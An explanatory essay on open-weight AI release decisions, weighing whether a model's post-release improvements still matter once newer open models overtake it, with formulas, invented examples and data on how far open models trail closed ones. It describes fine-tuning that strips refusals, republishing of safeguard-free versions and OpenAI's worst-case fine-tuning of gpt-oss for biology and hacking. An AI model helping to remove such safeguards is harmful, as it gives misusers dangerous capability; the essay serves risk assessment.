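# Does an open-weight model's later growth still matter once newer open models surpass it?

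## What is the disagreement about?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can run and modify because its weights are available to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and give access through an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that most publishers of weights withhold the training code and data. This hinders researchers who want to reproduce a model, but not people who want to use or modify one.

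After a developer releases an open-weight model, other people keep improving it, and the developer can't stop them or take the model back. A developer who thinks some level of capability is too dangerous to publish therefore has to keep the released model far enough below that level to leave room for later improvements, and has to decide how many months or years of improvement to allow for. On one view, a short period is enough because newer open models soon overtake any single release, after which its further growth adds little danger. On the other view, the period has to be long because old models stay in use and are cheap, familiar starting points for people who want to cause harm.

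### How a released model gets better

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than the original training used, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. The released model used as the starting point is called the base, and the result is called a fine-tune. A fine-tune is one kind of derivative, a term that also covers models changed in other ways, such as by editing the weights directly. Anyone can publish a derivative, and others can build on it.

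Fine-tuning is only one source of post-release gains, the capabilities that people add to a model after it is published. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues sorted these gains into five groups: teaching a model to use tools, prompting it better, wrapping it in programs that organise its reasoning (scaffolding), choosing the best of many candidate answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning. One of their examples is Toolformer, a fairly small language model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken roughly twenty times as much computation to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The fine-tuning cost about a thousandth as much as Toolformer's original training. Many organisations can afford a thousandth of the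 cost of training a leading model, though few can train one from scratch.

Some fine-tuning only stops a model from refusing harmful requests. This differs from a post-release gain because it exposes abilities the model already had. A developer can account for it at release by testing a version without the refusals, which isn't possible for techniques that don't exist yet.

### Why nobody can take a release back

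In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it.

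Part of the reason is that copies spread. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model from its pages, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or kept on a disk. Open models are also harder to fix. When the developer of a closed model repairs it on its own servers, every user gets the repair. The developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, and a person who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to install the correction. That person can also switch off any content filter that came with the weights.

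The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* accepts that a release cannot be rolled back but offers two partial remedies. Halting downloads slows the spread, and a developer can "accelerate the obsolescence" of a harmful model by releasing a safer replacement. The second remedy depends on people giving up a model when a better one arrives. The two sides disagree partly about whether the people who worry safety researchers do that.

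A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI took this into account when releasing its model GLM-5.3. The company first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and could have reversed either step. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

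### Threshold, margin and horizon

The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator judges open release unacceptable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of expert-level skill in virology, because a model with that skill could let untrained people engineer a biological weapon. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a closed model, because nobody can monitor or cut off the users. They also make it depend on how much harm a society can absorb, so better screening of DNA orders, for example, could raise it. It is simplest to hold the threshold fixed while examining everything else.

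The developer's rule is then to release only if

$$C_0 + G(H) < T$$

where $C_0$ is the model's measured capability at release, $T$ is the danger threshold, and $G(H)$ is the post-release gain that people will achieve over a horizon $H$, the period after release that the developer chooses to count. The safety margin is the distance $T - C_0$. The rule demands a margin larger than $G(H)$.

$C_0$ should be measured under worst-case conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessments of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, and Davidson and colleagues want evaluators to use the best enhancements available at the time of testing, though they regard the result as a lower bound on what the model will eventually do. $G$ is a forecast and therefore uncertain. Capability also varies by field. A fine-tune can raise a model's skill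 in chemistry without changing its skill in hacking, so a developer would have to apply the rule separately in each dangerous field.

None of this settles the horizon $H$, and that choice alone can determine whether the developer publishes the model. For example, on an invented scale where the threshold is 100, a model scores 80 at release and outsiders improve it by one point a month. The developer publishes with a one-year horizon, because the sum is 92, but not with a two-year horizon, because the sum is 104.

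A longer horizon cannot make $G$ smaller, because people keep the techniques they have already found. The horizon would stop mattering only if the gains levelled off before they used up the margin. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when people stack several techniques on one task, but they expect new techniques to keep arriving, so a developer could not safely assume that growth will stop in time.

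Closed-model developers have an easier version of this problem. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start below the level that a developer considers dangerous. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a dangerous task as passed if the model managed it one time in ten, and added that developers may need less of a buffer if they watch how people use the model and respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the developer may test more often or adjust the alert level if progress suggests that the buffer has become too thin. Such a developer needs a horizon that reaches only to the next round of tests, because it can restrict the model after that. The publisher of an open-weight model can run the same tests a year later and learn that the model has become dangerous, but can do very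 little about it. Its horizon therefore has no natural end, and something outside the developer's control has to set one.

### The two positions

People who make the supersession argument think the horizon should end when a newer open model surpasses the old one, meaning that the newer model is more capable even after counting everything people have added to the old one. They accept that release is permanent and that people will keep improving the old model, but they expect other developers to release a model that surpasses it sooner or later. From then on, a person looking for dangerous help can get more of it from the newer model, so the old model's later gains give that person nothing new. Most techniques that improve the old model should also improve the newer one, so the old model has no obvious way to regain the lead. On this view, a margin that covers growth after that date prevents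 no harm and holds back a model that researchers, small firms and security teams could have used. Tse and colleagues endorse the underlying premise that an open model which merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. They do not draw the conclusion about horizons, and they warn that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may come later.

Holders of the persistence argument reply that people still have the old model after a newer one surpasses it. They know its quirks, own hardware that runs it, and can find guides to modifying it and versions with the safeguards removed. Someone planning harm needs only a model that is good enough for the job, which may be much less capable than the best one available. If later improvements make an old model good enough, they create another way to do harm, possibly for people who could not have managed the newer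 and larger model. *Superintelligence Strategy* states the underlying worry that the weights stay accessible permanently, while improvements can raise a model's capabilities well beyond what its first safety evaluations revealed. Misusers don't each need the skill to make those improvements, because, as Tse and colleagues note, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. On this view, the horizon should last as long as people who might do harm still find the model worth using, which could be many years after newer models surpass it.

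### Capability and added risk

People on both sides often confuse how capable the old model can become with how much that capability adds to what the world already has. The formula above covers only capability. The release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

Neither a model's own capability nor its rank among open models reliably shows how much harm its release adds. Suppose an old model crosses the danger threshold four years after release, when a dozen better open models have been above it for two years. The developer's forecast was wrong, since the model did become dangerous, but the harm traceable to its release may be close to nothing. Or suppose a model is far below the open frontier (the capability of the best open-weight model available at the time) on general tests, but somebody fine-tunes it for a narrow, dangerous task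 to which nobody has adapted the newer models. Its general rank would then be a poor guide to the harm it adds.

People who make the supersession argument never denied that old models keep improving, so evidence of that improvement does not refute their argument. Nor does a chart on which newer models lead refute the persistence argument. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks from successive releases can add up to a large total, even if each looked acceptable when the developer decided to release the model.

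### The facts that would decide it

Much of the dispute comes down to matters that researchers can at least try to measure.

1. How quickly do newer open models overtake a given release? If it takes a few months, the supersession argument allows a thin margin. If it takes years, even someone who accepts the argument in full needs a thick one.
2. Do improvements carry over? A training recipe or a piece of scaffolding that works on any model lifts the newer models too and leaves the order as it was. Work that fits only the old model could bring it level again, perhaps in a single field.
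3. Do people go on using surpassed models? If nearly everyone drops them within months, the persistence argument loses much of its force. Heavy use would not prove danger by itself, since most of it may be harmless.
4. Which models do misusers pick, and why? This bears on the risk more directly than general use does. It is also much harder to observe, because nobody sees what happens to a model after the download.
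5. Will new open releases keep coming? Overtaking depends on other developers, who may stop publishing because of cost or regulation, or because their own models have come too close to the threshold. The old model would then stay at the open frontier, and all of its later growth would count.

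## Why would being surpassed make later growth irrelevant?

The supersession argument, that a model's later growth adds no danger once a newer open model surpasses it, depends on five premises.

1. The harm people can do with AI depends on the best model they can get.
2. Newer open models overtake the old one, even after counting its post-release gains.
3. Methods that improve the old model also improve the newer ones.
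4. Users move on to the newer models, including users who plan harm.
5. A developer deciding whether to publish may take other developers' releases as given.

### What a release adds

Call the released model A. Let $A(t)$ be its capability at time $t$ after release, including everything people have added to it by then. Let $R(t)$ be the capability of the best other open-weight model at that time, also with its gains. The counterfactual contribution of releasing A is

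$$D(t) = \max\{A(t),\, R(t)\} - R(t)$$

or in words, the best capability openly available with A minus the best available without it. While A leads, $D$ is the size of its lead. Once A falls behind, $D$ is zero, and further growth leaves it at zero unless A catches up again.

The numbers in this example are invented. A scores 100 at release, and outsiders steadily add 6 points over the first year. The best rival, meaning the best open model from anyone else at each moment, starts at 97 and rises by 14 points a year as new versions come out. The danger threshold is 105. The last two columns show what happens if rival releases stop at month 6.

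| Month | A | Best rival | A's contribution | Best rival, if releases stop | A's contribution, if releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 97 | 3 |
| 3 | 101.5 | 100.5 | 1 | 100.5 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 102.25 | 102.25 | 0 | 102.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 103 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 8 | 104 | 106.3 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 10 | 105 | 108.7 | 0 | 104 | 1 |
| 12 | 106 | 111 | 0 | 104 | 2 |

If releases continue, the rival passes A after 4.5 months. It would have passed A after 2.6 months if nobody had improved A, so the improvements keep A ahead for about two more months. They never raise the open frontier by more than 1.3 points. The rival crosses the danger threshold at about 7 months and A crosses it at 10, when anyone can already download a model that scores almost 109.

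A developer who looks one year ahead would refuse to publish A, because A would reach 106, which is above the threshold. A developer who looks ahead only until the rival passes A, at month 4.5, counts just 2.25 points of growth and publishes it. On the supersession view, the second developer is right, because A's later growth never gives anyone more than they could already get from the rival.

### What happens if a premise is false

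The formula uses one number for the open frontier, but the best model a person can get depends on their money, hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Smaller models need much less. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80GB graphics processor. Suppose the rivals in the example are too big for a particular attacker to run, and the best other model this person can run scores 95 throughout the year. For this person, A contributes 5 points at release and 11 points a year later, and takes them over the threshold at month 10. So $R(t)$ has to be the score of the best alternative available to the people one is worried about, which may be well below the top score on a leaderboard.

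The argument also requires newer models to overtake A before outsiders' improvements take A past the threshold. If outsiders improved A by 12 points a year instead of 6, the rival would need 18 months to catch up. A would cross the threshold at month 5 and would be the only open model above it for nearly two months. Its developer would have published the first dangerous open model, and the rival's eventual lead would not undo whatever people did with A in the meantime. A chart of release-day scores cannot show whether this happens, because it leaves out later improvements.

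Even after a newer model overtakes A, a new training method could put A back in front. At month 9, A has 104.5 points and the rival has 107.5. A method that adds 5 points to both leaves A three points behind. If the method works only on A, perhaps because it relies on years of work on that model, A jumps to 109.5 and leads until month 12. A could also regain the lead in only one dangerous field, such as virology.

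The supersession argument does not need to assume that users move on. Thousands of people might still use A at month 12, including some who plan harm. If they would have used the 111-point rival had A never existed, A's release did not make them more dangerous, and sticking with it may even leave them with a worse tool. A's growth adds risk only through people who would not or could not have switched. Supporters of the argument can also point out that anyone willing to download an improved version of A could download the rival instead. That reply is weaker for people who already have A running and get a better tool to plug into it, since improving A may take them less work than replacing it.

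Taking other developers' releases as given involves a forecast and a moral claim. The forecast can be wrong. In the table's last columns, rival releases stop at month 6, with the best rival at 104. A matches that rival at month 8 and is the only model to cross the threshold at month 10. From then on, all of A's growth adds to what people can get. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper about building fully open search systems, raises the same possibility for ordinary users. Developers may make their next models proprietary or attach stricter licences, while an organisation that already has the weights can keep training them.

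However, this part of the example assumes that nobody improves the last rival model after it comes out. If outsiders improved it by half a point a month, the rate at which they improve A, it would stay one point ahead of A and cross the threshold at month 8. A halt in new releases puts A back in front only if people also improve A faster than the newer models they already have, which a long history of tools and guides for A could help them do.

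The moral claim has a different weakness, because contributions that are negligible individually can be large jointly. Suppose two developers publish equally capable models in the same week, both above the threshold. The formula gives each release a contribution of zero, because the other model would have been available anyway. Yet together the two releases took the open frontier past the threshold. Whether a developer has a duty not to rely on others in this way is a separate question.

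If an analyst measures a model's harm against a world where nobody publishes any model like it, newer open models don't reduce the estimate, because the comparison removes them too. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, makes this comparison for models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates about 100,000 expected deaths a year, with a lot of uncertainty, relative to a world where no models of that kind have open weights and closed ones have good safeguards. He still thinks such releases may do more good than harm by helping safety research on more powerful systems, so he disagrees with the supersession argument about how to count the harm, not about whether to publish.

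Greenblatt also mentions that published weights can leak advances in a developer's methods. If rivals learn from A, $R(t)$ is higher than it would have been without A's release, so the formula would understate A's contribution.

### Marginal risk and time

The formula measures capability, and the corresponding measure for harm is marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

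They applied the steps to two cases. For software that automatically finds security holes, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, share the result with non-experts and run it on a phone or laptop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps. They said this left those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not make them wrong.

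Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences changed. They asked assessors to state their assumptions about how capabilities would improve and how far running costs would fall. They also allowed hypothetical baselines, so an assessor could in principle compare a release with the open models expected a year later.

But none of the six steps specifies the date of the comparison or the period over which to add up the risk, and none accounts separately for gains made after release. In the invented example, A after a year is 9 points better than the rival that existed when A came out, but 5 points worse than the rival that exists by then. The framework allows either comparison, so a person will think A's growth matters a great deal if they pick the first and not at all if they pick the second.

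Discussing sexual images in the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues say that people will go on misusing models already released even if future models have robust safeguards. For an attacker, a newer model that resists misuse can't replace an older one that doesn't, however high the newer model scores. $R(t)$ should therefore include only models that an attacker could get to do the harmful task.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

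OpenAI used marginal risk in its decision to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. In separate runs, they then trained it for biology, with access to a web browser, and for hacking, using security contests that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

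They compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the other three. On four more run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, mostly by small amounts, but on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models even before the extra training. The training made little difference in hacking. No model completed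 any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the additional techniques the researchers tried added at most four percentage points.

Small gaps in these results deserve little weight, since some of the error ranges Wallace and colleagues report were several points wide. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on the test of practical biological know-how, where the fine-tuned version had scored a point above o3. The same paper notes that the best open and closed models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on that test, so the open models were close to the experts as well as to one another.

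OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came "near to matching" the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues say that both findings, one about the model's own level of danger and the other comparing it with other open models, contributed to the decision to publish.

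This comparison was made at one date with open models that already existed, so OpenAI did not have to forecast anyone else's releases. That makes its conclusion easier to defend than the supersession argument. But the researchers tested what an attacker could add with the methods of mid-2025 and did not predict what people would add later. They acknowledged that larger datasets, better scaffolding or further training on biological texts might produce more. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods under a confidentiality agreement, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on gpt-oss and publishes the result for others to build on. That case would fall outside the threat model that OpenAI had asked METR to consider. OpenAI also did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

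Wallace and colleagues did not give the three rival models the same malicious training, so they conclude that they underestimated what those models could do at worst. If the training would have worked equally well on the rivals, gpt-oss added even less than the scores suggest. This applies the premise about shared methods to a real case, but the study did not test whether the premise holds there.

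Comparisons like this also become easier to pass over time. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls OpenAI's approach "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. A later developer can include gpt-oss in the baseline and find that its own model adds little risk, and the next developer can do the same. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and advise developers to weigh a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

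### Who argues from supersession?

Most people who defend open releases by pointing to other models are talking about the moment of release. Tse and colleagues would let developers use lighter checks for a model well below the best closed models. But for an unrestricted release, they also want the risk from later modifications, such as malicious fine-tunes, to be broadly acceptable. They make no exception for modifications made after a newer model has taken the lead.

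Other defenders argue that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless, and that good people can use it to defend themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up this case with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". If that is right, a single developer's refusal to publish achieves little, but this doesn't settle how long to count a model's improvements. The post also claims that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it", which would mean there is no later growth to count. That claim is plausible in its context, which is whether such people could become frontier developers themselves, but it is false as a claim about all improvement, as Toolformer and other inexpensive fine-tunes show.

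Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* offers another defence. It responds to alarm about a future open-weight equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos model by noting that people have called open-weight models extremely dangerous before. Past false alarms are a reason to examine new alarms closely, but a developer can't use them to determine when a model's growth stops mattering.

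Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, comes closer to an argument about horizons. He asks how much a release adds to what a group of people can do by a given date, if the group might obtain an adequate substitute some other way in the meantime, for example by theft or from a foreign developer. If the group finds substitutes at a constant rate $\lambda$ and the released model gives it useful capability $q$, the expected addition at time $t$ is

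$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

In his baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.95 a year, an average wait of a little over a year. The amount the release is expected to add for them falls to 39% of its original value after one year and 15% after two. When such attackers are likely to have an equivalent by the chosen date, he writes, "release adds little to them." Opportunistic attackers may have no other way to get a substitute, in which case their $\lambda$ is close to zero and the release keeps almost its full value to them however much time passes. He assumed these rates to explore the model and did not measure them.

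Commey uses this to compare publishing a model with restricting access to it, and does not conclude that developers can ignore post-release gains after some date. His equation could not support that conclusion because $q$ is fixed, so a substitute that is adequate at release stays adequate forever. If people keep improving the released model, an attacker who found a match for the original may have to wait for another that matches the improved version. The equation also holds $\lambda$ constant, which assumes that substitutes never stop arriving. The supersession argument works only if substitutes keep arriving and each is good enough to replace the old model, including any improvements made by then.

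## How soon is an open model surpassed?

How far open models trail closed ones doesn't measure how soon one open model overtakes another, though people who discuss this question usually cite that lag, which is a matter of months. Open models could average four months behind closed ones whether a new open model takes the lead every three weeks or every six months.

The supersession argument depends on how long a model remains the best open model, and on how long it remains the best one that someone can run on the hardware they have. The second matters for attackers who can't run the largest models. Far more has been published on a different measure, the lag of open models behind closed ones, which has some use as a forecast.

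### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3 months and about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of 4 months and 8 points since January 2026.

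An analyst measures the lag in time by looking up when a closed model first scored at least as high as the open model, and the gap in points by subtracting the open model's score from the best closed score on the same day. Using the average rate of progress to convert one into the other gives the wrong answer here. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of almost seven months, but the measured lag is four months.

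The gap in points and the lag in time don't match because closed models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. It was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading closed model at the time. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points, although the lag grew by only three days.

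The lag also grows by a day for every day without a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted from the day each model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it still led the open models. Other major releases started between 71 days (Llama 3.1-405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open models, could fall up to nine months behind.

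Hacking is the best-measured of the dangerous fields. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. It got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, in a simulated 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the overall lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

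The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. So two government institutes with different tests roughly agree about GLM-5.2.

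It is less clear whether the lag in hacking is still shrinking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes code to exploit security holes. The lag may have widened, or the tests may differ. AISI had warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

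Anthropic's researchers describe a faster catch-up. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, confirm GLM-5.3's ability in experiments where it broke into six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The faster catch-up doesn't contradict Barry's longer lag, because two models can share an ability and still differ a lot in how often they succeed.

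Results also depend on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *Open and Closed*, a comparison by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, found that an open model matched Opus 4.6 within a month on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems. On CAISI's private programming test, in which models rewrite software in another language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 despite coming out four months later. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on the CAISI test, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

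The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks. For each one, the lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score. In 2026 it was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because open-model developers trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or tuned their models to that style of test. Some of the difference could also come from the private testing, since evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and still found the model weaker on the private programming test.

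A developer whose open model is well ahead of the others can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate when they will catch up. If its model is as good as the best closed one and the lag holds, other open models should catch up in about 4 months on general tests, 4 to 7 months in hacking, and perhaps 8 to 10 months if private benchmarks are the better guide. These estimates leave out abilities that open models haven't matched yet, so they could be too short for one that proves unusually hard to copy.

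### How long the best open model keeps its lead

Most developers publish models closer to the existing open frontier, and for them the record of past leaders is more useful. The table lists the successive best open models from June 2024 to April 2026. The release dates and scores come from Epoch AI's tables of October 2025 and May 2026. The waiting times are calculated from those dates and are not Epoch's own figures.

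| Best open model | Released | Score | Days until a better open model | Days until one at least 3 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 125.5 | 46 | 164 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.1 | 118 | 156 |
| Mistral Large 2 (November version) | 18 November 2024 | 128.5 | 38 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 132.3 | 25 | 88 at most |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | – | 128 at most | – |
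| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 | 127 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 | 83 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 | – |

The median lead lasted about two months, and none lasted much more than four. Kimi K2.6 ended the last one on 20 April 2026.

Some of these changes at the top reflect very small leads. The November version of Mistral Large 2 beat Llama 3.1-405B by less than half a point, and DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Qwen3-235B Thinking by 0.7. Epoch's margin of error for a single model typically runs from about 3 points below its score to 7 points above, so a small lead could easily be noise. The last column therefore counts only leads of at least 3 points. By that standard, the median wait was about three and a half months, and the longest was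 more than eight. A lead of 3 points may still be noise, but a developer who wants to be reasonably sure that a better model is available should plan on the wait for a lead of that size.

Unlike the other models in the table, the original DeepSeek-R1 is included because RedMonk found that, when it came out, it beat every other model, open or closed, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Its listed wait is the longest it could have been, because another model may have passed it before DeepSeek's own update did. Epoch recalculates its scale from time to time. The May version of R1 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 table and 142.2 in the later one, so scores above that row can't be compared with scores below it. If the list omits a model that briefly led, some of the waits in the fourth column are too long.

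DeepSeek's models held the lead for 211 consecutive days, from December 2024 to July 2025, and twice in that time a newer DeepSeek model overtook an older one. In the other eight cases in the table, a different developer's model took the lead. A developer asking what its release adds to other people's models can't count its own next release as a substitute. If we leave out DeepSeek's other models, DeepSeek-V3 led for up to 100 days rather than 25, until Meta's Llama 4 Maverick overtook it.

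Serious new contenders kept arriving every one to three months after April 2026, though no single set of published scores covers all of them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when Z.ai released it on 16 June, 57 days after Kimi K2.6. AISI expected the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at the end of July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a November model, in the lead in early December.

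The table covers only models that led when they came out, and most releases never lead. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025, it scored 140.8 on this index, and two open models already scored higher. The developer of such a model may still need a margin for later growth, because the index measures general ability, and a model that is behind overall can be ahead in one dangerous field.

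Every score here is also for a model as its developer released it. The supersession argument holds only if the newer model beats the older one with all the older one's later improvements, which can take longer. In the invented example earlier, it took 4.5 months instead of 2.6.

### What fits on one graphics card

Most of the leaders in the table are too large for a home computer. An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and copied on Longterm Wiki found that a consumer graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best AI of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use could be somewhat longer.

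Epoch's list runs to the end of October 2026 and has no newer version of this study, but Epoch's May 2026 table allows a rough check. The table includes Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to fit on the gaming card by Epoch's criterion. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash in February 2026, and it scores 144.9, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. So the August 2025 estimate seems to have held up, if the downloadable version performs as well as the hosted one.

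This is again a lag behind the frontier, but the supersession argument depends on how long a small model stays the best of its size. Nobody seems to have published that, though the same table gives one upper limit. Qwen 3.5 Flash is less than a third of the size of gpt-oss-120b, came out less than seven months later, and scores about 4 points higher. If gpt-oss-120b was ever the best open model for a single 80GB processor, it stopped being so within seven months, and probably sooner, since other models may have passed it in between. The margins of error for the two scores overlap, so even the seven-month limit isn't certain.

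Open models of a fixed size have improved greatly over several years. RedMonk compared a Llama model with 7 billion parameters from July 2023 with IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model from May 2026. On a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, Llama scored about 15% and Granite 93%. A Granite model with 30 billion parameters also matched Llama 3.1-405B, released two years earlier, on a test of writing short programs. These are mostly the developers' own figures, on old benchmarks that nearly every recent model passes, and IBM is a client of RedMonk. The jump from 15% to 93% is clear even if the figures are imprecise, but it is little help in estimating how many months the old model stayed competitive.

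Small models haven't improved this much at everything. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge with about 14,000 questions, the best small model in RedMonk's data was still an early one from the French company Mistral, which scored a little over 70%. This may be partly because developers of newer models report other benchmarks instead. Better training may also have improved small models' reasoning more than their factual recall, because a small model has less room to store facts. If so, an older small model would keep its value longest for tasks that depend on specialised knowledge.

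Newer models of similar size aren't always better. Meta released Llama 3.1-8B a month after Google's Gemma 2 9B, and it scored a point lower on Epoch's index. Someone with only one consumer GPU could cautiously plan on six months to a year before a clearly better model arrives. That range is based on the lag behind the frontier rather than a record of small models, so it may be too long or too short.

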